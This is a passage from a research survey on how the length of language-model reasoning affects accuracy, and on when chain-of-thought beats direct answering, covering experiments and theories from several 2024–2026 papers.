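Gan and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning and recorded the length at which the reasoning settled. This length was longer for harder mathematics problems, shorter for more capable models within a family, and similar across five training algorithms. They treat it as the best length but did not compare accuracy at other lengths. The pattern also fits the simpler account from Wu and colleagues, in which harder tasks need more steps and better models can take larger steps.

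### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Experimenters can test the effect of length directly by making a model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) did this with three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model wrote the marker that ends its thinking, the experimenters replaced it with the word "Wait".

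The smallest model shows the pattern on GSM8K:

| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (normal thinking) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

On MATH-500, accuracy also rose at first, by about 1.5 points, and then fell to 78.3%, below the 83.2% of normal thinking. The questions and the model were the same at every length, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the curves. The curves are averages, though, so accuracy may have risen early on some questions and fallen slowly on others.

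Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve by the spread of the model's answers. In their theory, answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward for being close to the truth. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and v is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

(1/√(2πv)) × exp(−d²/(2v)).

The chance of a good answer is highest when v = d², where v is the variance of the model's answers and d is the distance between its usual answer and the truth. If the usual answer is far from the truth, a little more spread makes a good answer more likely, but too much makes it less likely. If the usual answer is already close, any additional spread lowers the chance. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion, because randomness produces them without any improvement in reasoning.

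The theory fits mathematics tests poorly. It assumes that close answers earn credit, but on GSM8K only the correct number counts, and random variation would rarely produce it. A gain of 5.1 points is easier to explain if the model rechecked its work and corrected some mistakes.

The evidence that answers became more scattered is also uncertain. On MATH-500, the reported entropy over final answers rose from 0.02 to 3.0. At 78% accuracy, an entropy of 3.0 would require the wrong answers to be spread over more than 1,000 possibilities per question, even if the unit is bits. So the measurement probably includes differences in wording as well as differences in the answers.

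A model has usually settled on an answer by the time it tries to stop. Forcing it to continue by adding "Wait" dozens of times suggests that the answer is wrong. Liao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added "Alternatively" to correct solutions. The fall to 70.3% therefore reflects both the repeated prompts to reconsider and the added length.

Accuracy did not fall when the same number of tokens was split among separate reasoning texts. Ghosal and colleagues had the smallest model produce several texts with a combined budget of about 16,000 tokens, then took the most common answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points over normal thinking. Voting removes some random mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it does show that the amount of computation did not cause the drop in accuracy.

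### Short and long answers to the same question

The length of a model's reasoning also varies without any intervention. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers from four models to each question in GPQA Diamond and a set of 90 competition mathematics problems. They excluded outputs that did not finish within about 32,000 tokens. For each question, they compared the answer with the shortest reasoning to a random answer and to the answer with the longest reasoning.

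| Model | Mathematics: shortest | Random | Longest | GPQA: shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

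The longest texts were much less accurate everywhere. The shortest texts were more accurate than randomly chosen ones, but by a smaller margin, at most 4 points on GPQA. An exceptionally long text is therefore a useful sign that the answer may be wrong, but these results are weaker evidence that shortening an ordinary text would improve accuracy.

A long text can also result from an attempt that went badly, as the matched comparisons by Wang and Reid suggested. Consistent with this explanation, on mathematics problems DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" an average of 352 times in texts that led to wrong answers, compared with 95 times in those that led to right ones.

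Hassid and colleagues also trained new models on different selections of reasoning texts. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.9% in mathematics after training on the shortest texts, 56.3% after training on a random selection and 56.0% after training on the longest. This is an intervention, so it is better evidence that brevity helps, but the gain is small and the shorter texts may also have contained better reasoning.

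The pattern is useful even if length does not cause the errors. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts at once, stopped when the first three finished, and took a vote among those three. This beat an ordinary vote among all the attempts with the same number of tokens.

The shortest response is not always the most accurate. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and ranked them by length. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest for the fourth-shortest response from one model and the second-shortest from the other. On the MATH benchmark, it was highest for the second-shortest response from one model and the shortest from the other.

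Su and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, which exaggerates the fall in accuracy among the longest responses. Wrong responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

### Length as a sign of difficulty

Comparisons across questions are the hardest to interpret, because models write more when a question is difficult. For example, a model might write 1,000 tokens per easy question and get 95% right, but write 8,000 per hard question and get 40% right. Longer reasoning would then look harmful even if changing its length would not affect accuracy on any question.

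Su and colleagues showed that difficulty itself lengthens the text. They looked at MATH questions that one of two models answered correctly all ten times. That model wrote an average of 1,691 tokens on questions the second model also answered correctly every time, and 2,833 on questions the second model missed at least once. Because all of the first model's answers were correct, wrong answers could not have caused the difference.

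In Hassid and colleagues' study, models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest third of the mathematics questions as on the easiest third. Within each third, correct texts were shorter than incorrect ones. On the hardest third of GPQA, however, correct texts were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer, so preferring short reasoning may not help there.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) groups questions by difficulty and compares each response's length with the average length of correct responses to the same question. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at nearly all lengths, and on the hardest ones it stayed low. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average and was lower for much shorter or longer responses.

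Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because length can make little difference on questions that a model almost always or almost never answers correctly. The result for the middle group is more informative, but these lengths also arose naturally rather than being assigned, so an attempt may have become long because it went wrong.

The explanation for the initial rise is less disputed. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that each question has a minimum number of tokens that a model's reasoning must exceed for the model to answer correctly. If this minimum differs between questions, average accuracy rises gradually as reasoning gets longer, even though the answer to each question changes abruptly from wrong to right. These thresholds explain why accuracy rises and then levels off, but the later fall needs a separate cause.

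*Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that each combination of model and task has its own "critical length", beyond which longer responses are less accurate. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason had higher critical lengths. A 2,000-token limit could therefore be generous for one model and too strict for another. The results are correlations, so stopping a model at its critical length might not prevent the errors seen in longer responses.

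## When step-by-step answering has lower expected error than direct answering

Theories of reasoning length mostly compare longer and shorter reasoning. Three theories from 2026 are more relevant to whether a model should reason before answering. They concern how mistakes spread from step to step, how many options a model has at each step, and whether the steps follow a common rule.

### Reasoning as a series of smaller questions

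Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, treat a model as an answer map, a function f that gives one answer to every question. A chain rule produces each new question from the original question and all the earlier questions and answers. In their main example, a chain rule with four steps turns 7 × 26 into easier questions:

| Step | Question | Correct answer |
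|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 × 14 | 140 |
| 3 | 7 × 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 140 + 42 | 182 |

The model's own answers feed into later questions. If it answers 15 at step 1, it faces 10 × 15 at step 2.

Let g be the answer map that is always correct. A question is recoverable if following the chain rule with g leads to its correct answer. Every product of a one-digit and a two-digit number is recoverable with this rule. If the rule skipped step 2, the last question would be 14 + 42, and even a model that made no arithmetic mistakes would answer 56, so the original question would not be recoverable.

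The reasoning risk is the average loss of the model's final answer, where the loss measures how far that answer is from the correct one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the reasoning risk is the error rate with reasoning.

### Splitting the risk in two

Let q_f be the last question the model reaches using its own answers, and q_g the last question it would reach if every earlier answer were correct. After reasoning, the model answers f(q_f). For a recoverable question, the correct answer is g(q_g).

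Zhang and colleagues assume that the loss ℓ obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one answer to another by way of a third never makes the total loss smaller. With f(q_g) as the third answer, this gives

ℓ(f(q_f), g(q_g)) ≤ ℓ(f(q_f), f(q_g)) + ℓ(f(q_g), g(q_g)).

The left side, averaged over questions, is the reasoning risk. The average of ℓ(f(q_f), f(q_g)) is the trajectory-mismatch risk, or wrong-path error. It compares the model's last answer on its own path with the answer it would have given on the correct path. The average of ℓ(f(q_g), g(q_g)) is the oracle-trajectory risk, or last-step error. It measures the model's error at the last step after a correct path.

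Suppose the model answers 48 to 7 × 6 and makes no other mistake. Its last question is then 140 + 48, which it answers with 188. If the loss is the numerical difference, the wrong-path error is 6 and the last-step error is 0. Their sum equals the true error of 6.

The sum can also overstate the error. Suppose the model makes the same mistake but also gets every addition 6 too low. It answers 182 to 140 + 48, which happens to be the correct final answer. It would have answered 176 to the correct sum, 140 + 42. Both parts are therefore 6 and their sum is 12, although the true error is zero.

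### Turning unfamiliar questions into familiar ones

Zhang and colleagues call the last-step error the "benefit" of reasoning and the wrong-path error its "cost". Since both are errors, the first is a benefit only in the sense that the last step is easier than the original question.

This happens when the chain rule leads to questions like those in the training data. There are 900 products of a one-digit and a two-digit number. A model trained only on one-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition may never have seen any of them, but the last question in the chain is always an addition. The same situation arises in domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another. Results from that field give a bound of the form

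last-step error ≤ training error + mismatch + remainder.

The training error here is the model's average error on the distribution of training questions. The mismatch measures how much the last questions differ from the training questions. The remainder does not depend on the model. Reasoning lowers the bound if it reduces the mismatch enough.

The bound covers only the last question. If the model is unreliable on 7 × 2 or 7 × 6, its mistakes there count towards the wrong-path error. The model's familiarity with the intermediate questions therefore matters as much as its familiarity with the last one.

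The framework can also apply to factual recall if we treat the last question as the original question plus the related facts the model has written down. The last-step error is then the error that remains when those facts are true, and the wrong-path error reflects the harm from false ones.

### Why a tiny mistake can have a large effect

Making the model more accurate does not guarantee a small wrong-path error, as Zhang and colleagues prove in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem relies on the idea of stability. A function is stable if a small change in its input causes at most a proportionally small change in its output.

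The model's answers, the steps of the chain rule and the loss all need to be stable. If any one of them is not, even if the other two are extremely stable, the wrong-path error can be as large as the loss can be while the last-step error is zero and the model's answer to every question is as close to correct as desired. This holds for any chain of at least two steps.

The proof constructs a case for each kind of instability:

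- The model's answers jump at one particular question, and a tiny earlier mistake leads exactly there.
- A step of the chain rule depends on whether an earlier answer is exactly zero. An answer of 0.001 sends the model down a completely different path.
- The loss gives no credit for near misses, so a minute difference in the final answer counts as a total failure.

These cases are artificial, but the last two resemble ordinary problems. A solution may need one formula when a quantity is zero and another when it is not, and most question-answering tests give no credit for a nearly right answer.

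### The amplification factor

If all three are stable, mistakes can grow only by a limited amount. Let φ be the most that a difference between two questions can grow when the model answers them, and δ the most that earlier differences can grow when the chain rule produces the next question. Let d be the largest distance between the model's answer and the correct one on any question.

The first question is the same on both paths, because it depends only on the original question. The model's answer to it can be off by d, so the second questions can differ by δd. The answers to those can differ by φδd plus a fresh mistake of d, and so on. With φ = 1, the largest possible differences between the questions on the two paths, in multiples of d, are:

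| Question | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | 4 | 30 |

The amplification factor α is the last row divided by δ, which gives 1.875, 4 and 15. For K steps, when φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1,

α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2).

The full bound is

wrong-path error ≤ (λφδ/2) × α × d,

where λ measures the stability of the loss. If the loss is the numerical difference between two answers, λ is 2 and the bounds for five steps are 0.94d, 4d and 30d. With ten steps, the amplification factors are about 2, 9 and 511. Mistakes therefore stay bounded when φδ is below 1, add up steadily when it equals 1 and grow exponentially when it is above 1.

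There is an exception when φ is below 1 and δ is above 1. With φ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the product is only 0.5, but the factor for five steps is 8 instead of 1.875. This is because the chain rule can build a new question directly from an earlier one, without using the model's answers, and the difference doubles each time it does.

In the multiplication example, an error of 1 in 7 × 2 is amplified to 10 after step 2, which makes the final answer 192. An error of 1 in 7 × 6 stays at 1.

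Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved in general, because for any values of λ, φ and δ they can construct a case that reaches it. The bound resembles the recursion of Jin and colleagues, in which each step also passes on part of the earlier error, but it assumes the worst case, in which errors never cancel out.

Training can make a model's wrong steps more likely to lead to a wrong answer. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) points out that a model often learns each step from correct earlier steps, but when it answers, it has to build on its own steps, which may be wrong. The paper develops training methods to limit the resulting accumulation of errors.

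### What the bound can and cannot decide

Zhang and colleagues present their results as a theory of when reasoning helps and when it hurts, but none of their theorems includes the error of a direct answer. To show that reasoning helps, one has to measure that error and find that it exceeds the bound.

Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong when it answers directly. If its wrong-path error is 10% and its last-step error is 5%, its error rate with reasoning is at most their sum, 15%, so reasoning helps. If the two errors are 25% and 10%, the triangle inequality puts the error rate with reasoning between their difference, 15%, and their sum, 35%, so reasoning could halve the error rate or increase it. Reasoning is certain to do harm only if the difference between the two errors exceeds the direct error rate.

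The amplification factor is even less informative for tests that mark answers right or wrong. The natural distance between any two different answers on such a test is 1. If the model would get even one possible question wrong, d is then 1, and φ and δ are at least 1 unless the answers or steps never vary. For five steps, the bound on the error rate is at least 4, or 400%.

Real mistakes also do less damage than the worst case. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) followed faulty steps in reasoning texts and found that early errors carried through to the final answer in 33.5% of cases. The model corrected the error in 29.3% and bypassed it in the other 37.2%. Late errors carried through in 22.5% of cases. Task difficulty mattered more than position. With three or four steps left, late errors carried through in 38.1% of cases on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, but in only 4.8%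 on GSM8K.

The theory also makes the simplifying assumption that the model always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas real models sample their answers. Zhang and colleagues expect that including this randomness would complicate the mathematics without changing the overall conclusions. The theory also fixes the number of steps in advance, whereas a real model can stop after any number of steps.

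The assumption that questions are recoverable is more serious. It requires a chain rule that would work if the model carried it out perfectly, but a real model has to generate its own method, which is often a bad one. Without this assumption, the bound needs a third part for the error that remains when every step is correct. This part is 182 − 56, or 126, in the version of 7 × 26 that skips step 2, and in general it has no upper limit. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the three parts are for a language model.

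### Splitting one large choice into smaller ones

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) compares reasoning with direct answering. It treats a question as a choice among N possible answers, and each reasoning step as a choice among fewer options. For example, three steps with four options each can single out one of 64 answers.

They argue that the error in a choice among m options is roughly

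c × m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d),

where D is the number of training examples, c is a constant and d is now the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Error rises with m for two reasons, each of which contributes a factor of m^(1/d). More options leave fewer training examples for each, so a new question is further from the nearest relevant example. The options also lie closer together, so the model has to distinguish between more similar inputs.

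A direct answer is one choice among N options. With reasoning, the errors of the separate steps add up to at most

c × D^(−1/d) × (m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)),

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers of options at each step and their product is N. Reasoning should help when this sum is smaller than N^(2/d). For a fixed number of steps, the sum is smallest when every step has the same number of options.

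For 64 possible answers, the relative errors are:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error, d = 2 | Relative error, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 64 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 12.0 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 17.0 | 14.3 |

The columns use different units, so numbers can be compared only within a column. The last row represents longer reasoning than the task requires, in which several paths lead to each answer. Nadgir and colleagues describe this as a lower effective number of options per step.

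The best number of options per step is

m* = e^(d/2),

which is about 2.7 for d = 2 and 7.4 for d = 4. If the shortest possible chain has more options per step than this, extra steps help up to a point. If it has fewer, extra steps do harm. The threshold does not separate reasoning from direct answering, however. In the last column, four options per step is below the threshold of 7.4, but three steps still beat a direct answer.

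The theory assumes that the same D, d and c apply to direct answers and to every step, and that the model can already tell which next steps are plausible. It also treats its formula for direct-answer error as exact, although the derivation gives only an upper bound. The true direct error could be much lower, so step-by-step answering might have higher error than direct answering even when the formula predicts the opposite.

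Nadgir and colleagues tested several parts of the theory:

- They sorted the images in CIFAR-100, a standard collection, into different numbers of categories. Error rose with the number of categories roughly as predicted when the categories were meaningful, but stayed about the same when they were random.
- They trained small language models on artificial deduction problems. Error was lowest when every step had the same number of options. Extra steps did harm when there were few options per step and helped when there were many.
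- They used five prompts to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 reason at different lengths about mathematics problems. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, but the hardest AIME problems showed no clear best length.

The deduction problems come closest to testing the threshold, because the experimenters controlled the number of options. Reasoning often did better than direct answering even when the first step had to distinguish all the answers and the later steps were trivial, a case in which it should have had no advantage. The researchers suggest this happens because the model splits even a single step into several tokens, and so into several smaller choices.

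On real questions, the threshold is very hard to locate because it depends exponentially on the dimension d. The CIFAR-100 results imply a dimension of 6.45, which the paper describes as close to an earlier estimate of 15. The threshold is 25 options if d is 6.45 and about 1,800 if d is 15. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the number of options in a real task is also difficult to measure.

In another GSM8K result, Qwen3-32B was far less uncertain about the next token in a human-written solution than about the answer when answering directly. This fits the idea that steps are easier choices. But human-written solutions keep the model on a correct path, so the result doesn't measure wrong-path error.

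### Steps that share a rule

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) study a model that has to learn a procedure from worked examples in its prompt. Each example follows a Markov chain, which starts in one of several states and takes T random steps. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the rule for that step. The correct answer is the most likely final state.

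A direct example shows only the first and last states, while an example with reasoning also shows the states in between. The theory assumes the model counts outcomes and picks the most common one, either for the whole process or for each step.

The number of examples it needs depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the most likely outcome and the next most likely. A smaller margin requires more examples, in proportion to 1/margin². Apart from constants and logarithms, the results are:

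| Type of example | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1/(μ × whole-process margin²) |
| Reasoning, every step has the same rule | 1/(T × π × step margin²), plus a term that also shrinks with T |
| Reasoning, steps have different rules | 1/(q × smallest step margin²) |

Here μ is the frequency of the rarest state at the start, π is its frequency in the long run, and q is its frequency at any single step. When every step follows the same rule, one worked example shows that rule T times, so the model needs fewer examples than when the rules differ and each observation helps it learn only one of them.

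The theorems assume that every state appears often enough and that each step has a clear most likely outcome. They also assume that picking that outcome at every step leads to the most likely final state. When every step follows the same rule, the starting state's influence must also fade reasonably fast.

Reasoning can lose when the rules differ. In one of the paper's two-state examples, the probabilities are:

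| Current state | Step 1: to state A | Step 1: to state B | Step 2: to state A | Step 2: to state B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

From state A, the first step has a margin of 0.2. Over both steps, a process that starts in A ends in A with probability 0.66 and in B with probability 0.34, a margin of 0.32. If it starts in B, the margin over both steps is 0.28. The smallest margin is therefore larger for the whole process than for the separate steps, so by this measure reasoning would need about twice as many examples as direct answering. Other probabilities give the opposite result.

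The main test used DeepSeek-Math-7B Base, a 2024 model, on artificial two-step problems. Each step applied a rule, such as adding 1 to a number with probability 0.8 and subtracting 2 otherwise. With 8 to 60 examples in the prompt, reasoning improved accuracy more when both steps had the same rule than when the rules differed. With different rules, reasoning was no better than answering directly for some numbers of examples.

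Two more realistic tests showed the same pattern. In one, the model added either the same number repeatedly or different numbers, with the total counting up again from zero after reaching a fixed limit. In the other, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used lists in the prompt to answer questions such as which city is the third largest in the second-largest state. Reasoning helped more when both rankings used the same measure, either population or area, than when one used population and the other used area.

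These tests support the prediction but not necessarily the explanation. Both models could already add and rank, so they did not have to learn the rules by counting. Repeating one operation may also be easier to do in writing than switching between two.

### What happens when the steps become noisier

In the simplest theory, any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, so reasoning becomes less useful as steps become more error-prone. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance of success as (1 − ε)^N for N independent steps with error probability ε. For five steps, raising ε from 1% to 5% lowers accuracy from 95% to 77%. If the accuracy of direct answers stays the same, the advantage of reasoning shrinks by 18 percentage points.

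In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, larger mistakes increase d, and the bound on the wrong-path error rises in proportion. With five steps and φ = 1, an increase of 0.1 in d raises the bound by about 0.09 when δ is 0.5 and by 3 when δ is 2. Direct answers come from the same model and may get worse too, so we cannot tell from the bound whether reasoning's advantage over direct answering shrinks.

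In the theory of Nadgir and colleagues, the effect of noise depends on whether it affects both methods or only the reasoning steps. Less training data raises the direct error and the reasoning error by the same factor, so the better method remains better and the gap in percentage points grows. If only the steps become less reliable, the advantage of step-by-step answering shrinks. For 64 answers with d = 2, the error of a three-step chain could grow about fivefold before it matched the error of direct answering.

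In the Markov theory, noise can increase the advantage of reasoning. Suppose there are two states, equally common at the start, and each of two steps usually leaves the state unchanged. The main terms of the formulas, leaving out the frequencies of the states, give:

| Chance of no change at each step | Step margin | Two-step margin | Relative examples needed, direct | Relative examples needed, reasoning |
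|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 123 | 5.6 |

Noise increases the number of examples both methods need, but much more for direct answering, because the two-step margin shrinks faster. In experiments by Wang, Dong and Lei, reasoning also saved more examples when there was more noise. For a fixed number of examples, though, the advantage in accuracy cannot keep growing with noise, because both methods can only guess once the steps are almost completely random.

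This result does not contradict the simple theory, because the noise is in the examples, not in the model's own reasoning. The noise also affects the examples' final states, so a model that sees only those has poor evidence too. In the prompts that Zhou and colleagues tested, false steps sharply lowered accuracy, but the examples' final answers were still correct, so direct examples would have contained no errors. Noise in the examples therefore gives reasoning an advantage only when it damages the evidence for direct answers more than the evidence for reasoning.

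## Whether the trade-off predicts results on question answering

Theories of step-by-step answering depend on quantities that are hard to measure on real questions, such as the wrong-path error. The simpler claim behind them is that reasoning helps when the useful information it adds outweighs the errors it adds. To test this claim, researchers have to measure both the information and the errors, then check whether those measurements correctly predict how reasoning changes accuracy.

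### What a fair test requires

Suppose reasoning lowers accuracy on a test by 3 points, and a researcher concludes that noise exceeded gain. If "noise" means whatever lowers accuracy and "gain" means whatever raises it, the conclusion only restates the result, and no experiment could contradict it. Repair and damage rates have this problem when they are calculated from the same answers as the net effect. Positive and negative targeted gains have it too, because they add up to the change they are supposed to explain.

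To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure gain and noise independently of the change in accuracy. For example, noise could be the number of false statements in the reasoning text, counted by someone who doesn't know whether the final answer was right. If accuracy then rose despite many false statements, that would count against the account.

Even with independent measurement, a researcher who tries many measures will probably find one that matches known results by luck. Researchers therefore have to make their predictions before seeing the results, and test them on datasets and models that played no part in choosing the measure. Li and colleagues compared their information measure with the benefit of reasoning on only nine datasets. A useful prediction also has to beat simple rules such as "reasoning always helps" or "reasoning helps in mathematics".

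Candidate measurements become available at different times:

| Measurement | When researchers can make it |
|---|---|
| Task type, confidence in the direct answer, internal state | Before the model reasons |
| Content of the reasoning text, such as calculations or false statements | After the model reasons |
| Repair, damage and targeted gain | Only with the correct answers |

A user can use only the measurements in the first row to decide whether to switch thinking on for a particular question. The content of the text can still help predict the effect on a whole dataset, because researchers can read a small sample and extrapolate to the remaining questions.

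### Task type, the rule to beat

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) present evidence in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic problems. They call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system for solving it, such as arithmetic or logic. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in total.

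| Type of task | Average gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| All other types together | 0.7 points |

Average performance rose from 45.5 to 56.9 on the first three types and from 56.1 to 56.8 on the rest. Differences in direct accuracy are unlikely to explain this contrast. With a repair rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.10, the predicted gain is 11.8 points at a direct accuracy of 45.5%, close to the actual 11.4. At 56.1%, the same rates predict a gain of 7.6 points, far more than the actual 0.7. A single pair of rates could match both results only if the two added up to about 1. Answers given after reasoning would then be right equally often whether the direct answer was right or wrong, which is implausible. The rates must therefore differ between task types.

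The researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH. On 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and other everyday reasoning, it produced a statistically significant improvement in only 59 of the 182 comparisons. Of those improvements, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which include mathematical subjects.

To find out where the gains on these two exams came from, Sprague and colleagues separated questions that contained an equals sign, or whose response from the model did, from the rest. These questions accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with reasoning.

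One advantage of the equals sign as a measure is that it doesn't depend on whether the answer was correct. But it often appears only in the response, after the model has started calculating. A user could generate an answer with reasoning and one without, and keep the reasoned one only if it contained an equals sign, but this would not save any computation. Predicting the effect of reasoning in advance would require a rule based on the question alone.

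Another experiment examined why reasoning helps on symbolic problems. Models first turned each problem into a plan, either a short computer program or a set of logical formulas. They then answered directly from the plan or worked through it in writing. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from the plan itself. Running the plan in an external program was usually even more accurate. These results fit the information account.

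The main weakness of the task-type rule is that researchers can widen its category of symbolic tasks after seeing the results, which makes the rule harder to test. When a task outside mathematics and logic showed a large gain, the researchers often attributed the gain, perhaps correctly, to a symbolic element in the task. They point out that a navigation task involves counting steps, and that each question in a set of moral scenarios combines two separate judgements.

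Models trained to think also gain on questions with no symbolic element, such as those in TriviaQA. Complexity was a weak predictor of gains on factual questions, so taking it into account does not fix the rule.

### Knowledge and reasoning scores on newer models

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between February 2024 and November 2025 on 24 benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks into those that mainly require knowledge and those that mainly require reasoning, and compared a standard prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt.

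| Benchmarks | Models that improved | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14 of 16 | +3.6 points |
| Knowledge | 9 of 16 | +0.1 points |

The change was statistically significant for reasoning scores but not for knowledge scores. This resembles the earlier pattern, but the test is not the same, because the reasoning group includes everyday-knowledge benchmarks such as CommonsenseQA and PIQA, on which Sprague and colleagues found little or no benefit from chain-of-thought.

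The standard prompt also did not prevent models from reasoning. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 77.8% with the standard prompt and 77.3% with the chain-of-thought prompt, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.6% and 83.3%. The smaller model probably wrote out its working under both prompts, so its near-zero gain is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

The median change in knowledge scores is small, but some individual models changed a lot. On SciQ, a set of science questions, chain of thought raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.5% to 81.0% and lowered Gemma-7B's from 85.5% to 64.3%. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's gain may come from answer formatting, because the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored 88.5% with the standard prompt and GPT-OSS-20B should know at least as much science. A rule based only on task type gives the same prediction for all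 these models.

### Symbolic tasks on which direct answers win

The task-type rule fails most clearly when a model has to infer a pattern from examples. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets, including grid puzzles, transformations of number lists and translation into invented languages. The models saw pairs of inputs and outputs, without any reasoning, and had to produce the output for a new input.

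Direct answers were about 30% accurate on average and chain of thought about 25%, a difference of 5.1 points. The gap was largest on symbolic tasks. In relative terms, direct answers scored 42% higher on those tasks and 10% higher on textual ones. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, chain of thought fell further behind as they added more.

Zheng and colleagues then tested separately whether models could find a rule and whether they could apply a correct one supplied by the experimenters. Models were worse at finding the rule. This may reconcile the results with those of Sprague and colleagues, who found that writing out reasoning mainly helps models carry out a plan. "Symbolic" would then be too broad a category, and it would be more useful to distinguish tasks by whether the model already knows the procedure. This distinction was proposed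 after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

Wrong rules explain only part of the harm. On MiniSCAN, a small invented language, models found the rule and applied it correctly in 5.3% of cases, but chain of thought gave the right answer in 16.7%. The models must often have answered correctly without relying on the rule they stated.

The position of the text also mattered. The researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. In another test, they moved the model's own reasoning from between the examples and the answer to before the examples. Accuracy rose substantially but remained lower than for direct answers. The words were the same in both positions, so a theory based only on the amount of true and false content would not predict this effect.

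Models trained to reason used about 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models answering directly, and were at best about as accurate. The comparison was between different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

### Questions about what other people believe

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. HiToM uses stories in which people move objects and deceive one another, and its hardest questions involve beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, emotions and intentions. The hybrid models provide the cleanest comparison.

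| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HiToM, it hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Many answers changed even where the net effect was small. Qwen3-32B answered 97 of the hardest HiToM questions correctly without thinking. With thinking, it got 39 of those wrong and correctly answered 49 that it had previously missed, although chance may account for some of these changes.

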